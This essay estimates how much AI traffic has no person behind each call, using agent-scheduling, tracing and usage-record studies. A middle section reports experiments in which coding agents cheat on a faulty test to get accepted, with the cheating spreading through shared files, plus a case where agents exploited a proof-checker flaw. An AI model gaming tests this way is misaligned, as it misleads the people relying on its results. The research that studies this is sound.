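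In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park observes that the reward in reinforcement learning increasingly comes from another model instead of a person who can check the work. Park worries that a model trained hard against an imperfect grader learns to satisfy the grader without solving the task. More calls between models won't necessarily correct this, because the grader may make the same mistake every time.

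Evaluations, which test a model without changing it, also involve many calls. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that a single researcher at Harvard Business School ran with 20,111 agents in total. Vaid counted each session that submitted work as one agent and allowed up to 20 tool calls per session, so the experiments may have involved as many as 400,000 tool calls. A program flagged submissions that showed signs of cheating, and other models then read all of those plus a random tenth of the rest. A large laboratory can presumably run far bigger tests.

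### Agents that schedule themselves

All these processes have a natural end, such as a final answer or the last row of a spreadsheet, but an agent that can schedule its own next run may not have one.

According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex can write the prompt for a scheduled run as well as set its time, and can revise the prompt when the task or its frequency changes. Reusable instructions known as skills can also create these schedules. In OpenAI's example, a skill that looks after a proposed code change could set up a recurring check for reviewers' comments and have Codex fix whatever they point out. Some "heartbeat-style" schedules return to the same conversation, so each run starts with the results of earlier ones.

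Suppose the clerk's regional report takes 340 calls, and at the end of each run the model decides whether to schedule another. If each run has the same probability p of leading to another, the average number of runs is 1/(1 − p). A p of 90 percent gives 10 runs and 3,400 calls on average, and a p of 99 percent gives 100 runs and 34,000 calls. The total has no upper limit, because any run might schedule one more. If the model always schedules another run an hour later, the clerk's one instruction leads to almost 3 million calls a year, until a spending limit or a person stops it.

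A run could also schedule more than one successor. If each run schedules two, the tenth round has 512 runs and about 174,000 calls.

Like a self-scheduling agent, the company's nightly program has no end date, but an employee chose how often it runs and what it sends. An instruction like "Keep an eye on this" is enough to start a self-scheduling agent, so a person may not have chosen either of those things.

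### How long agents work

The study by Johnston and colleagues is the best evidence on how long agents work without a person, although it doesn't measure exactly that. They compared people with personal Codex accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own staff. For each user, they added up the time Codex spent on *turns* in a day. A turn here is everything between a user's message and Codex's final reply, so it can contain hundreds of calls. (Anthropic and GitHub use the word for a single pass through the loop.) Turns that ran at the same time counted separately, so three agents working for the same hour counted as three hours.

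Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on June 11, 2026, the median was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours in an average day, up almost 88 percent since early April. OpenAI's summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives a rounder figure of more than 60 hours.

Sixty hours of agent work in a day means an average of two and a half agents are running at any time. If all of it happened in an eight-hour working day, seven or eight would be running at once. One person can't follow all that closely, so much of the work must be unattended or nearly so. The number of calls is harder to estimate, but if each agent made one call every thirty seconds, sixty hours of work would include 7,200 calls.

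Johnston and colleagues' definition includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, so an agent that waited 20 minutes for someone's approval would apparently count as working the whole time. It excludes non-interactive turns, such as those run by a batch script. The 60 hours therefore come from tasks that people started and left running, and omit some of the calls least likely to involve a person.

OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, because they have no limits on how much AI they use and their employer encourages them to use it. In the week before June 11, nearly 29 percent of those using Codex ran five or more agents at once. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two at once. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* points out that most people who use AI still chat with it. Fewer than 1 percent of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks had used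 Codex.

The study found that in May 2026, 25.6 percent of individual Codex users made at least one request for work that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. This is an estimate of human working time, not of how long the agent ran unattended. It is based on a 0.1 percent sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional and not exact.

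All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, including two outside academics it paid as contractors. The Next Web noted that every statistic in the paper comes from a company with a financial incentive to promote Codex. That incentive is a good reason not to follow OpenAI in treating its staff as a preview of how everyone else will work. The finding that most outside users run one agent at a time is perhaps easier to trust, because it is less flattering to the product.

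### When one model's work changes another's behavior

Who writes the calls between models may matter if those calls do more than pass results along. Vaid tested whether one agent's work can lead another to break a rule.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Its instructions were to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified, and not to write code just to pass the tests. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke that rule to pass the faulty test. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and when they worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

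Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file. The file contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would be more likely both to see cheating and to cheat. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file, varying one thing at a time. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's high starting rate seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence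 was a routine description of how the software worked, but it had much the same effect as permission. In another experiment, it alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty file and no such sentence.

Catching the cheats didn't fully solve the problem. When Vaid added a model as a reviewer, it rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these submissions in the file also cheated, because they had learned a method that passed the test.

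For a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

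Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Messages could also make agents more honest. In one experiment without labels, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. The same kind of warning had much less effect once the file had marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which leaves open how often one would arise without help. tbreak, a technology site, reported a case where one did, in a Google DeepMind study. In the study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and shared a library of results. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained about them without a person prompting them.

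None of this measures commercial traffic. Vaid gave every agent a task with a faulty test, but most tests at a software company can presumably be passed honestly, so 94 percent isn't an estimate of how often commercial agents cheat. A simulated network of 256 agents can't show how many companies run similar networks. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three prominent real incidents involving groups of agents, which shows that the danger exists outside simulations, but not how common it is. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team thinks interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those involving people, but this is a forecast.

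The effect also needs a channel through which one model's work reaches another, such as a shared file, a chat or a code repository. Many automated calls have no such channel. In the online shop's batch job, each prompt contains one review and the list of categories, so a wrong label on one review can't influence the label on the next.

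## Finding the last human act behind a call

Anyone who traces a call back far enough will reach a person, even if an agent scheduled the call for itself. The *last human act* behind a call is the most recent thing a person did without which the software would not have sent it. Someone with full records can find it like this:

1. Identify the trigger.
2. If a person didn't cause it directly, find out what did, and keep going back until a person appears.
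3. Note what the person did, how long before the call, and how many calls have followed from it.
4. Note whether the person knew that software would call a model, and whether they could have foreseen what this call would contain.

The trace should skip work that keeps the whole system running, such as an accountant paying the provider's last invoice or a technician restarting the server. A literal reading of the definition would include these acts because the call would have failed without them, but that work doesn't explain any particular call.

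### Four calls

The last human act is easy to find when a clerk pastes a complaint into a chat window and presses Enter. That keystroke triggers the call about a second later, and the clerk chose every word of the question. Even then, one keystroke can trigger more than one call. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analyzes a day of traffic from three deployed applications, mentions "auxiliary" calls that the surrounding software makes for its own purposes. If the chat product also asks a model to title the conversation, for example, the clerk has triggered a second call without knowing it.

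Step 87 of a coding agent's run is triggered by the result of a command, which the model requested in its 86th answer, and so on back to the programmer's prompt. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of four Microsoft 365 workloads, makes the same distinction between the first call of a turn, which the user initiates, and the later ones, which the software issues without new human input. The time since the prompt depends on the agent's pace. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 seconds from the start of one request to the next in an automatic loop on an agent platform run by the Chinese company Ant Group. At that pace, step 87 comes about 12 minutes after the prompt. The programmer could have foreseen that the agent would read files and run tests, but probably not which ones.

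The last human act may be more recent than the prompt. If the programmer approved a command after step 70, that approval is the last human act behind step 87, 17 calls earlier. A user's answer to an agent's question can also be the last human act. On Ant Group's platform, the median wait after such a question was 47 seconds, but questions to the user made up only 0.4 percent of tool calls, so tracing a call back would usually lead straight to the prompt.

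Runs of 87 steps are unusual on that platform, where 99 percent of the tasks that users started took 39 requests or fewer. Runs that long are probably more common in coding. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own work with two coding agents and collected about 350,000 model steps in roughly 4,300 sessions. Sessions averaged 81 steps, although one session can include several prompts.

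Suppose a gas company has 120 pressure stations. At 3 a.m. every night, a program sends each station's readings for the day to a model and stores the answer, "normal" or "check". The clock triggers these calls, but the last human act behind them was an employee saving the schedule entry 425 nights ago. About 51,000 calls have followed. The employee wrote the instructions and knew that the calls would go out, but couldn't have known what the readings would be.

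A clock also starts the online shop's nightly review labeling, but the program sends one request for each new review. It would not have sent this request if a customer hadn't posted a complaint about a kettle at noon, so by the definition, posting that review is the last human act.

The same thing happens more directly with email. A customer emails the gas company at 11:40 p.m. about a doubled bill. Software that monitors the inbox passes the text to a model, which drafts a reply for a clerk to see in the morning. The email's arrival triggers the call, so the last human act is the customer pressing Send a few seconds earlier.

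| Call | Trigger | Last human act | How long before | Calls so far | Did the person expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Keystroke | Clerk presses Enter | A second | 1 | Yes, nearly word for word |
| Step 87 of a coding run | Result of a command | Programmer sends the prompt | 12 minutes | 87 | In outline |
| Nightly pressure label | Clock | Employee saves the schedule | 425 nights | About 51,000 | The call, but not the readings |
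| Draft reply to an email | Email arrives | Customer presses Send | Seconds | 1 | The text, but not the call |

If a call has a person behind it whenever a person's act triggers it, the draft reply has one. But that person can't read the draft, correct it or stop it, and was hoping to reach a human being. The employee who connected the inbox to the model eight months ago is in the opposite position, having known that there would be calls without knowing what they would contain. In a case like this, the trace should continue past the customer to the last person who knew that software would call a model. (Which of them is legally responsible for the draft is another matter.)

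### Typing, searching and leaving the company

Code autocompletion is a hard case because the trace is so short. A programmer's editor may send a call whenever the typing pauses and show the model's guess at the next line in grey. The last human act is a keystroke a fraction of a second earlier, by someone who is looking at the screen and wrote much of the text in the request. But the programmer didn't ask for anything, and if they resume typing, the editor may discard the answer before anyone reads it. They probably last made a decision about these calls when they switched the feature on.

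*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic at Alibaba's cloud business, counted 276 million requests to a code-completion model in one week, or about 456 a second. The rate varied especially sharply between the afternoon and the early morning, as one would expect if people's typing triggers the requests.

AI summaries in web search are similar. Someone who types "boiler losing pressure" may only want a list of links, but the search engine also sends the query and some pages to a model and prints a summary at the top. The searcher triggered the call and wrote part of it. Unlike the customer who emailed the gas company, the searcher also receives the answer and can ignore it. If the search engine stores the summary and shows it to the next thousand people with the same query, their searches don't trigger any calls, and the last human act behind the summary they read is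 the first person's search.

A job can also keep running after its author leaves the company. Suppose the employee who scheduled the pressure labels left in the spring. The job runs under a service account, so closing the employee's own account doesn't affect it. The last human act is still saving the schedule entry, but there may be nobody left at the company who can explain what the labels are for or whether anyone uses them.

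Then in June an administrator moves the company's programs to a new server and copies all 300 schedule entries across. This is similar to the technician's restart, but the copied entry now triggers the calls, so copying it is arguably the last human act. The administrator may never have read the entry, so the most recent person in a trace can know less about a call than someone further back.

### Records, and where the trail breaks

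Each of these traces needs records beyond the provider's bill. For the pressure label, the company needs the schedule entry and a history of who changed it and when. For the draft reply, it needs a log that connects each call to the email that triggered it. For step 87, it needs an identifier linking each call to the one before, plus a record of every approval and answer the programmer gave during the run.

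NVIDIA's developer guide *Agent Tracing* describes how to record these links. All the model calls and tool records in a run share a session identifier and a trajectory identifier, and a sub-agent's records should also include the identifier of its parent's trajectory. The developer has to make the program pass these identifiers along whenever it starts another process that can call a model. If the program launches a sub-agent without passing on the parent's identifier, the sub-agent's calls will appear to have no parent.

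Shared API keys can make it impossible to trace a call to any of these records. Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the freight company Flexport, complained that shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service", according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026).

A gateway, a server through which a company sends all its calls, can make the last human act harder to find, because the provider may then see only the gateway. But it can also help. Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for websites, launched a gateway in August 2026 that checks which employee or automated system is sending each request and writes the verified identity into the log. This is an improvement, but the identity alone doesn't show whether a person acted to send the call. If a clerk's scheduled task sends a call at 4 a.m., the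 log may well contain the same name as when the clerk is at the keyboard.

The provider has trouble even telling which calls belong to the same run. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed two hours of traffic from a commercial coding-agent service on Alibaba's servers. The requests had no session identifier, and one user ID could belong to a person or a whole organization. They also note that a proxy, a server that forwards other people's traffic, may hide where a request came from.

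Wang and colleagues reconstructed the sessions from the text. Each request from an agent repeats the conversation so far, so they linked two requests from the same user if the later one began with all of the earlier one and had a turn number one higher. They could do this without reading the prompts, by comparing hashes (codes computed from the text) of successive 512-token blocks.

This method can trace step 87 back to step 1. It would presumably fail if the agent had replaced a long conversation with a summary, since the next request would then begin differently. It also can't go back beyond step 1, so if a program wrote the first prompt, the method can't identify the person behind that program.

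The records needed to trace a call can also be split between companies. Suppose someone tells a personal AI agent on Monday to look for a cheap kettle. At 4 a.m. on Thursday, the agent opens an online shop's website and asks a question, and the shop's software calls a model to answer it. The shop can trace the call back to the agent's visit, but Monday's instruction is in the records of the company that runs the agent.

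Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on November 5, discusses this problem for agents that run on somebody else's computers, such as Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains that such an agent is an intermediary, so the website sees the agent instead of the user. VPNs (services that route a person's traffic through another computer) and browsers that run in the cloud were already intermediaries of this kind. Websites could block them and ask people to switch them off, but Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once agents make up most of the traffic. A website would then have to decide whether to trust the intermediary without direct information about the user.

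Cloudflare expects that agents may soon overtake people in web browsing, but Rijo points out that it gives neither a date nor a figure for current agent traffic. Cloudflare also sells tools for managing agents. Still, its description of what a website can see doesn't depend on the forecast. One of its remedies is a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users. With such an ID, the shop could tell that Thursday's visitor was the same account as last week's, but not whether the account's owner had asked for anything since Monday.

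### What usage records suggest

An outsider usually has much less information, perhaps a list of calls with times, sizes and account numbers. Two very large studies analyze such records. *ServeGen* covers 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months at Alibaba Cloud Model Studio. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models in the year to April 2026. It calls the provider "CompanyX", but two of its five authors work at Chutes, which hosts models, and the public dataset has Chutes in its name.

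Both studies were meant to help engineers plan their servers, and neither separates human calls from automatic ones. Any conclusion drawn from them about who was behind a pattern is therefore an informed guess. The much smaller Ant Group study, which covers 11.7 million requests over two weeks, records whether a user or an automated process started each task, so it can be used to check some of the signals. Automated processes started 35.8 percent of the tasks.

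#### Gaps between calls

Nixon and colleagues measured the time between consecutive requests from the same user to the same model. About half the gaps were under a tenth of a second, and around 80 percent were under ten seconds. One person can't read an answer and type another question in a tenth of a second, but a "user" here is an account. The account may belong to an app with thousands of people using it, so requests that close together may come from different people, each waiting for an answer.

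Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of one small model's 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests, and a client could be anything from one person to a chatbot company. Separate accounts may also share a single source. Nixon and colleagues saw many accounts become active at the same times, and suggest that someone may have been spreading one application's traffic over several accounts to get around usage limits.

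Gaps between turns in a conversation are more informative. In *ServeGen*, the gaps for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, clustered around 100 seconds, which is plausible for people reading long answers. Of the three models that Nixon and colleagues examined closely in the Chutes data, DeepSeek-R1 had the longest gaps and a model popular for coding agents had the shortest.

However, the Ant Group labels show that the timing of user-started and automated tasks overlaps heavily. When one task continued another, the median gap was about one second, whether a user or an automated process started the next task. Only the longest gaps differed much, with the top 1 percent exceeding 25 minutes for user-started tasks and 22 seconds for automated ones. On that platform, then, a long pause between tasks was better evidence of a person than a short pause was of a program. A long pause wouldn't be good evidence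 of a person with a nightly job, which waits a day between runs. Even within a task, an agent occasionally paused for a quarter of an hour while waiting for its sub-agent.

Xiang and colleagues also measured how unevenly requests arrive, using the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Perfectly regular calls have a burstiness score of 0, calls arriving independently at random score 1, and calls that come in bursts score more than 1. Traffic to the general-purpose models was often bursty, which the researchers attribute partly to programs that submit many requests together. Traffic to a role-playing model, which people typically use through a chatbot, was not bursty on the day they analyzed. This is consistent with people's calls arriving at random and programs' calls arriving in bursts, though thousands of unrelated programs, each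 sending an occasional call, would also produce a score of about 1.

#### Exact periodicity

An account that sends a request at exactly 2:00 every night is almost certainly running a scheduled job. Nixon and colleagues plotted accounts' activity over 30 days and found several that sent requests at regular intervals. They attributed such patterns to "recurring daily activity or scheduled jobs", so a person's habits may also explain them. *ServeGen* does not report on fixed intervals.

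More precise timestamps would help distinguish scheduled calls from a person's, since someone who asks for the news every morning won't ask at the same second each day. Schedules also often show up quickly. At Ant Group, 88 percent of recurring automated tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour.

Scheduled calls don't always arrive at regular intervals, though. Programmers often add a random delay so that many jobs don't start at the same moment, and retries also change when calls are made. Calls triggered by events, such as the gas company's draft replies, have no fixed timing. Failing to find a regular interval therefore proves very little, although finding one is good evidence of a schedule.

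#### Daily and weekly rhythm

Requests at Alibaba peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. In the Chutes data, traffic was highest on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening by Greenwich time. This timing alone doesn't show that the daytime peak comes from people and the night traffic from machines.

The Ant Group data partly support this. Tasks started by users followed the working day, while automated ones were spread more evenly through the day and night. But this pattern concerns only how tasks begin. When a programmer starts an agent at ten in the morning, all 87 calls fall within office hours, although the programmer sent only one of them. Agents sent most of the requests in the coding traffic that Wang and colleagues collected between 10 a.m. and noon, at peak usage. The gas company's draft replies would also follow a human rhythm, because customers write most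 of their emails while they are awake.

At Ant Group, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level. Night traffic is a poor estimate of automated traffic because it excludes calls that agents make for users during the day and includes requests from people working late. The estimate is even less reliable for a worldwide provider, whose traffic could stay level day and night because its users are spread across enough time zones.

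Cloudflare (2026) described a related problem with telling people from bots on websites. Detection depends on patterns in how people use their devices, and those patterns have changed. In one of its examples, an enthusiast automates a booking for concert tickets that go on sale at night. A program visits the website at an odd hour, but it does so for a person who wants the tickets.

#### Tools, streaming and batch endpoints

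A request that ends with a tool result almost certainly came from an agent's loop, not directly from a person. Neither of the two large studies reports on this. Xiang and colleagues leave tool calls to future work, and Nixon and colleagues infer agent use from the size of requests, since coding agents tend to send long prompts and get short answers. In their data, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred during the year, while prompts stayed about the same length. More agent use could explain that, but so could more labelling, which also turns long texts into short answers.

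Tool use is better evidence that an agent is running than that no person is present. A clerk's chat question may need a web search, which is a tool, while the pressure labels need no tools. At Ant Group, both automated and user-started tasks used tools, but running commands on a computer accounted for 82 percent of tool calls in automated tasks and 49 percent in user-started ones.

*Streaming* means sending the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which is mostly useful to a reader who is waiting. Nixon and colleagues found that streaming became less dominant over the year as calls returning the whole answer at once took a larger share. This suggests a shift toward software that can't use a partial answer. *ServeGen* has no figures on streaming. Streaming doesn't reliably show whether a person is waiting, because a developer may leave it on in a program that nobody watches, and a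 chat product may hold back the whole answer until a filter has checked it.

Use of a batch endpoint, the address that accepts batch jobs, is the clearest sign that nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, though an employee may have submitted the file by hand. Neither large study reports how much traffic goes through batch endpoints. An outsider can infer little from the absence of a batch, because a nightly program can send its requests one at a time through the same endpoint as a chat product, and many companies presumably don't change a job that already works.

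#### One label or one question

All these signals are weakest for a single call. Suppose a provider receives a 300-word complaint with the question "Is this customer reporting a gas leak?" and returns "No". Whether a clerk or a program sent it, the provider sees one request and one short answer, with no tool use or follow-up.

Even whole tasks can be hard to identify as user-started or automated. At Ant Group, the median task of either kind had two requests. Prompts in automated tasks were shorter, with a median of about 27,000 tokens compared with 52,000 in user-started tasks, but the ranges overlapped enough that a prompt of 35,000 tokens would have been unremarkable in either.

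The leak question is much easier to classify if the same account sends 399 more like it within a minute, all with identical instructions. That is a reason to classify whole accounts or keys. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, does this with its customers' keys. But one key can serve several purposes. If the gas company uses the same key for its clerks' questions by day and its pressure labels at night, any single classification of that key will be wrong for some of the calls.

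## Estimating how much AI traffic has no person behind the call

OpenRouter reports the share of its tokens that pass through API keys it labels agentic, which is close to, but not the same as, the share of calls that no person triggers. Zheng and colleagues found an automated share of 35.8 percent at Ant Group, but they counted tasks rather than calls. Google and Anthropic publish figures that cover parts of their traffic and measure other things. An estimate for AI use as a whole has to combine these figures and guess at what they leave out.

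The test used so far is whether a person's act triggers that particular call. By this test, the later steps of an agent's run have nobody behind them, even if the user is watching the screen. If every task at Ant Group had two requests, the median number, people would have started 64 percent of the tasks but triggered only 32 percent of the requests, because software sends the second one.

### OpenRouter's labels

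OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains that the company labels every key each month as agentic, human or mixed. The signals include how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly one request follows another. OpenRouter then adds up the tokens under each label.

On February 6, 2026, agentic keys on OpenRouter used more tokens than human keys for the first time. In the last week of September they used about seven times as many. In October they accounted for 76 percent of all tokens, up from 8 percent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

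If every key were either agentic or human, a seven-to-one ratio would give agentic keys 88 percent of the tokens. The October figure is lower because its total includes mixed keys. If the ratio was still seven to one in October, human keys had about 11 percent of the tokens and mixed keys about 13 percent.

People's share of tokens could shrink while their use of the platform grew, because total traffic rose so much. The platform handled 790 trillion tokens in October, nearly 25 times January's total, which puts January at about 32 trillion. Human and mixed keys together used roughly 190 trillion tokens in October, about six times what all keys used in January.

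The labels can be wrong in both directions. The online shop's review job calls no tools and has one turn per conversation, so only its speed distinguishes it from a person. A programmer who approves every step of a coding agent's work probably has a key labeled agentic, although a person is behind many of the calls.

OpenRouter's charts leave out resellers, the customers who sell access on to others. They also leave out what people type into ChatGPT or the Gemini app, which don't send their traffic through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, and developers were early users of agents. Its human share is therefore presumably much lower than the world's, even though a company with a large overnight job may well go straight to a provider for the batch discount.

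OpenRouter also handles only a small share of the world's AI traffic. In late 2025 it handled over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion, according to *State of AI*, a study by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2026 SaaStr, a publication for software companies, put OpenRouter at 28 trillion tokens a week and roughly 1 percent of the world's use. By October it was handling about 178 trillion a week. Google's API traffic grew by 40 percent from the second quarter to the third (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If the rest of the world's use grew at about that rate, OpenRouter's share would now be 4 or 5 percent. That is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for OpenRouter's traffic to be representative of everyone's.

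### Tokens, output and calls

Agents use so many tokens partly because they resend the whole conversation at each step, usually for a short reply. In September, just under 90 percent of agentic tokens on OpenRouter were cached prompt tokens, and around 1 percent were output, including the model's reasoning. For human keys, output was around 12 percent of tokens, and new prompt text was more than half.

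If human keys use 100 tokens, including 12 of output, and agentic keys use 700, including 7 of output, human keys still account for 63 percent of the output.

That result is fragile. It reverses if the true output share for agents is above 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 percent, and OpenRouter gives only the rounded figure. It also reverses if agentic keys use more than 12 times as many tokens as human ones. That ratio rose from one to seven in a little under eight months, doubling about every twelve weeks. At that pace it would have reached 12 around the beginning of December 2026.

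Two other units give results in between. One is uncached tokens, which the provider has to process afresh, and the other is money. At the prices OpenRouter lists for Claude Sonnet 5, a million new prompt tokens cost $2, a million cached ones 20 cents and a million output tokens $10. OpenRouter calculates that a million agentic tokens cost about 51 cents. A million human tokens would cost between $2.28 and $2.96, depending on how many are cached. The table compares the two kinds of key at seven to one, leaving out mixed keys and assuming all the traffic went to one model.

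| Unit | Agentic keys | Human keys | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 7 million | 1 million | 88% |
| Tokens not cached | 0.91 million | 0.62 to 1 million | 48 to 59% |
| Cost on Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.60 | $2.28 to $2.96 | 55 to 61% |
| Output tokens | 0.07 million | 0.12 million | 37% |

Agents look dominant in the first row and much less so in the last, though both rows come from the same week of the same company's data, so people can quote whichever suits their argument. A count of all tokens is probably the least useful measure for most purposes, because resending one long conversation a hundred times isn't a hundred times as much use. Output tokens are closer to what a person might read, although they include reasoning that people usually skip.

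The claim that a person starts every call is about calls, and none of these units counts them. A count would need the average length of a call for each kind of key:

agentic calls ÷ human calls = 7 × (tokens per human call ÷ tokens per agentic call)

If the average human call uses 4,000 tokens and the average agentic call uses 10,000, agentic keys make 2.8 calls for every human one. If the average agentic call uses 50,000 tokens, they make only 0.56. The two kinds of key make the same number of calls when the average agentic call uses 28,000 tokens, seven times as many as the human call. Ant Group's automated tasks had shorter prompts than the ones users started, so it isn't obvious which kind of key makes more calls. Even if OpenRouter published the number of requests for each label, a count of calls with no person behind them would have to exclude those that people triggered through agentic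 keys, such as the first request of each run.

### What Anthropic means by automation

In September 2025, Anthropic reported in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people and companies use Claude, that 77 percent of business uses of its API involved automation. That figure doesn't measure the share of calls with no person behind them.

In the Index, automation means that someone delegated a task to Claude, while augmentation means that the user and Claude worked on it together. When the gas company's clerk pastes in a complaint and asks for a summary, with no follow-up, the exchange counts as automation. So does the identical call that the nightly program makes at 2 a.m. The category describes how the work is divided within the exchange, so it can't be used to tell whether a person or a program made the call.

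Anthropic's report also counted about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, as automation, although people type nearly all of those requests. A request counted as automation can therefore still have a person behind it.

The automation category can also miss calls that no person sends. Suppose a program has one model draft a reply, a second model criticize it, and the first revise it, five times over. A classifier that reads the transcript might well label this collaboration. The Index relies on such a classifier, since its measures come from asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). A transcript often has no evidence of who wrote the prompt.

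The later figures are harder to interpret. Using a sample from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was still moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated work on the API. But the marketing news site PPC Land reported that automation on the API had dropped sharply in the same study, and attributed this to a change in how workflows are classified. On Claude.ai, augmentation barely changed, from 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 53 percent in February. If the change in classification caused the drop on the API, the drop isn't evidence that people became more involved in those calls, and the original 77 percent may depend just as much on how workflows were classified.

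PPC Land also reports that the API is used for automated trading and market operations, in which software monitors positions and proposes investments. This use is closer to the question because PPC Land describes a human as largely absent from the individual interactions, but it does not give the share of traffic involved.

In daily figures Anthropic published in June 2026, the share of personal conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, rose from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. The API had a similar pattern, at a lower level. This looks like evidence that people are behind the API's traffic too, since a scheduled job would do the same work on a Saturday as on a weekday.

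The weekend rise in the personal share of calls is weaker evidence of human callers than it looks, because it reflects the mix of calls and not their number. Suppose the API handles 100 work calls and 10 personal ones on Friday, then 50 work calls and 10 personal ones on Saturday. The personal share rises from 9 to 17 percent, although the number of personal calls stays the same. The 50 work calls missing on Saturday could have come from people who are now off work, from a program that processes what those people produce, or from a schedule that runs only on weekdays. Some of the traffic follows the working week, but people aren't necessarily sending those calls.

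In the June report, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth when people used chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article. When they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the same purpose, the median session had a single human prompt. Any calls the agent made after that prompt, perhaps dozens, had no person behind them in the sense used here. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products to people delegating more of the same tasks.

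### Codex and ChatGPT

A similar problem arises at OpenAI, where counting users and counting tokens could lead to opposite conclusions about how much its agent, Codex, is used. Fewer than 1 percent of the individual users whom Johnston and colleagues counted had used Codex at all.

But a single agentic task can consume far more than a hundred human chats, according to SaaStr's account of its discussion with OpenRouter's chief operating officer. If 1 percent of OpenAI's users had Codex, and each used 100 times as many tokens there as the average person uses in ChatGPT, Codex would account for half of their combined tokens. Its share would be 9 percent at ten times as many tokens per user, and 91 percent at 1,000 times.

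These multiples are illustrative. If the output shares on OpenRouter also applied at OpenAI, Codex would produce only 8 percent of the output in the case where it had half the tokens. So we could infer little from Codex's token share alone about how many people are behind OpenAI's calls.

Dividing traffic by product would not cleanly separate calls with a person behind them from calls without one. A coding agent's share would include the prompt a programmer typed and the approvals the programmer gave, while ChatGPT's share would include scheduled tasks that run while their owners are asleep. For a single company, this division is still better than nothing, because most calls in a coding agent have no person behind them and most calls in a chat window do.

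### Alphabet's totals

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI traffic at Alphabet, Google's parent company, was more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. He put API traffic at roughly 19 billion tokens a minute.

Over a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, the API processed about 820 trillion tokens, or 26 percent of the total. On Alphabet's *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported a slightly earlier figure of more than 16 billion tokens a minute from customers' direct use of the API. That is 22 percent of the May total, though the total would have been smaller at the time.

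Pichai described the 3.2 quadrillion as tokens processed "across our surfaces", without specifying whether this includes the API. If it doesn't, the API's tokens must be added to the total, which makes the API's share 20 percent. Between a fifth and a quarter of Google's tokens therefore went through the API in the spring.

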